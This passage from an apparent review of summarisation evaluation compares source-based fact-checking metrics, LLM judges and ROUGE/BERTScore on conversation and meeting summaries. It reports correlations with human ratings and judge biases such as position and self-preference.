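*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a source-based metric checks facts in summaries of telephone conversations. In this method, GPT-4o extracts individual facts from the summary. A smaller model, trained to recognise whether one text supports another, compares each fact with every five-line stretch of the conversation. A fact counts as supported if any stretch scores above a threshold.

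The researchers first tested the metric on statements that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. At the threshold they adopted, the metric accepted 92% of the supported statements but also 60% of the unsupported ones. A stricter threshold reduced these figures to 85% and 39%. Some of the labels were questionable, but most of the wrongly accepted statements had the wrong tense or the wrong speaker. For example, the metric accepted the statement that speaker A acts in the television series *Murphy Brown*, when A had said only that "he" does.

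ROUGE and BERTScore also barely detect these mistakes. Reading the transcript helps a metric only if its model can follow who is talking about whom.

For speech, evaluators must also choose which transcript the metric reads. Sung and colleagues summarised the conversations from correct English versions and from automatic ones with recognition and translation errors. In one Spanish call, Carlos drove a relative to a visit and received no help there. The summary of the automatic version described Carlos as showing a lack of interest. This is an error according to the correct transcript, but it might pass as well supported if the metric reads the automatic transcript, which is usually the only one available. A human-written reference has an advantage here if its writer listened to the recording.

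Garbled input also led GPT-4o to write vaguer summaries. Faithfulness stayed above 90% on average, but the share of important facts covered fell by nearly half. A judge that checks only for false statements would therefore miss most of the drop in quality.

In a small test with 12 participants and 132 ranked pairs of summaries, the coverage score had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with informativeness, and the faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.26 with accuracy. Participants agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs, so the correlations could hardly have been much higher.

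### Better results with specific questions

The most encouraging results come from studies that break quality down into facts or yes-or-no questions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLM judges with human labels on six kinds of text, three of them conversational (council meetings, interviews and booking dialogues). For English summaries, Pearson correlations were 0.55 to 0.67 for faithfulness and 0.65 to 0.74 for completeness. Results varied only moderately between the six kinds of text, so the judges can't have failed badly on conversation.

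Two features of the design probably raised these correlations. The human annotators saw arguments and suggested labels from Llama 3.1, which was also one of the judges. One of the eight summarisers, mT5, produced content that was only 12% faithful, compared with 78% to 89% for the others, which gave the judges many easy cases.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback (2025)* used even narrower questions. For 522 customer-support conversations, a GPT-4o judge and human annotators decided whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised and were true to the conversation. Scored against an expert's answers, the judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times faster. A customer-support conversation usually has a clear problem and outcome, which makes notes on it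 easier to judge than notes on a two-hour discussion.

Newer models still need to be checked against expert ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on news summaries. The models' agreement with experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was negative, perhaps because the models were told to penalise formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. If so, a prompt detail unrelated to the quality being measured can distort a judge's scores.

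### When counting words worked well

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for simple metrics. The researchers studied short highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people judged whether it contained an error. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the share of people who found a hallucination, with signs set so that positive values are good.

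| Metric, compared with the description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of the highlight's words found in the description | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.58 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.39 |
| Newer model trained on logical inference | 0.67 |
| Older model trained on logical inference | 0.08 |

Counting shared words did nearly as well as the best trained model and far better than the older trained model. But all these metrics compared the highlight with its source, so the result doesn't support the usual use of ROUGE or BERTScore, which is to compare a summary with a reference summary.

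It probably doesn't extend to meetings either. If a highlight mentions views of the Hudson River but the description is of a hotel in Dubai, the error is easy to detect because "Hudson" isn't in the description. In a 9,000-word transcript, most of the words in a false sentence will occur somewhere, and a sentence that states the opposite of what was decided may use only words from the meeting.

Schmidtová and colleagues also found LLMs unreliable at marking errors in another 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, and o3-mini marked too few. But the human annotations were poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts found no real error in slightly more than half of the passages they reviewed. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with each group of annotators about as well as the two groups agreed with each other.

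The simple metrics also did badly on these annotations. The correlation dropped from 0.63 to 0.17 for shared words and from 0.39 to 0.06 for BERTScore F1. The good results for word counting and the bad results for LLM judges come from different data, so the study doesn't show that word counting is better.

### Biases measured on summaries

*Blind to the Human Touch* used nine small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, as judges and collected over 94,000 of their choices between human and machine summaries. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Many chose the same position both times, regardless of which summary was there, especially when the two summaries had similar wording. Larger models tended to pick the last summary and smaller ones the first. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this problem but takes twice as much compute.

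The judges rarely preferred the human summary. Most favoured the machine summary more when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, so they tended to reward summaries that ROUGE would score lower. The paper calls this a bias, but it includes no human judgments of which summary was better. Readers sometimes prefer the machine summary too, as *LCFO* found with GPT-4o-mini.

LLM judges don't always favour their own summaries. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 rated its own lower. Using a judge from a different model family than the summarisers is still sensible.

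### What ROUGE and BERTScore still offer

The clearest advantage of ROUGE and BERTScore is that they need less computation than metrics that read the transcript. MESA includes the transcript in each of its first two steps, so checking one summary of an average QMSum meeting for eight types of error means processing about 190,000 tokens. Using five copies of the model at each step could bring the total close to a million. ROUGE needs only the two summaries and runs on a laptop, and BERTScore needs only a small model.

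The older metrics are also repeatable. With the same texts, software and settings, ROUGE gives the same score every time, and BERTScore does too apart from tiny rounding differences. In Kirstein and colleagues' tests with a single GPT-4o judge, the average hallucination rating had a standard deviation of 0.29 points across three runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed with themselves more than human raters agreed with each other on news summaries, but the judges' agreement with experts varied widely. A provider may also change or withdraw a commercial model, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

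According to *Summarizing Speech*, ROUGE became the standard for speech summaries soon after its introduction. Reporting it therefore lets researchers compare new systems with old ones without rerunning the old ones, many of which no longer exist. The comparison is only meaningful if the scores come from the same dataset, references and version of ROUGE.

These strengths are enough to detect breakdowns. ROUGE scored minutes from the wrong meeting much lower on average, and a sudden drop in scores after a software update can show that a system has started to produce empty or garbled text. Source-based metrics aren't always better at this. Sung and colleagues ran a damaged model that produced meaningless strings of characters. SummaC, an older source-based metric, gave these strings an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for normal summaries of the same conversations. ROUGE would score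 such strings near zero because they share almost no words with a reference.

ROUGE and BERTScore can also narrow down a long list of systems when the aim is to cover the content of good references and the systems' outputs are similar in style and length. The remaining systems need closer comparison by people, or by a judge the team has tested on its own transcripts. Neither score is enough to approve an individual consultation note for use.
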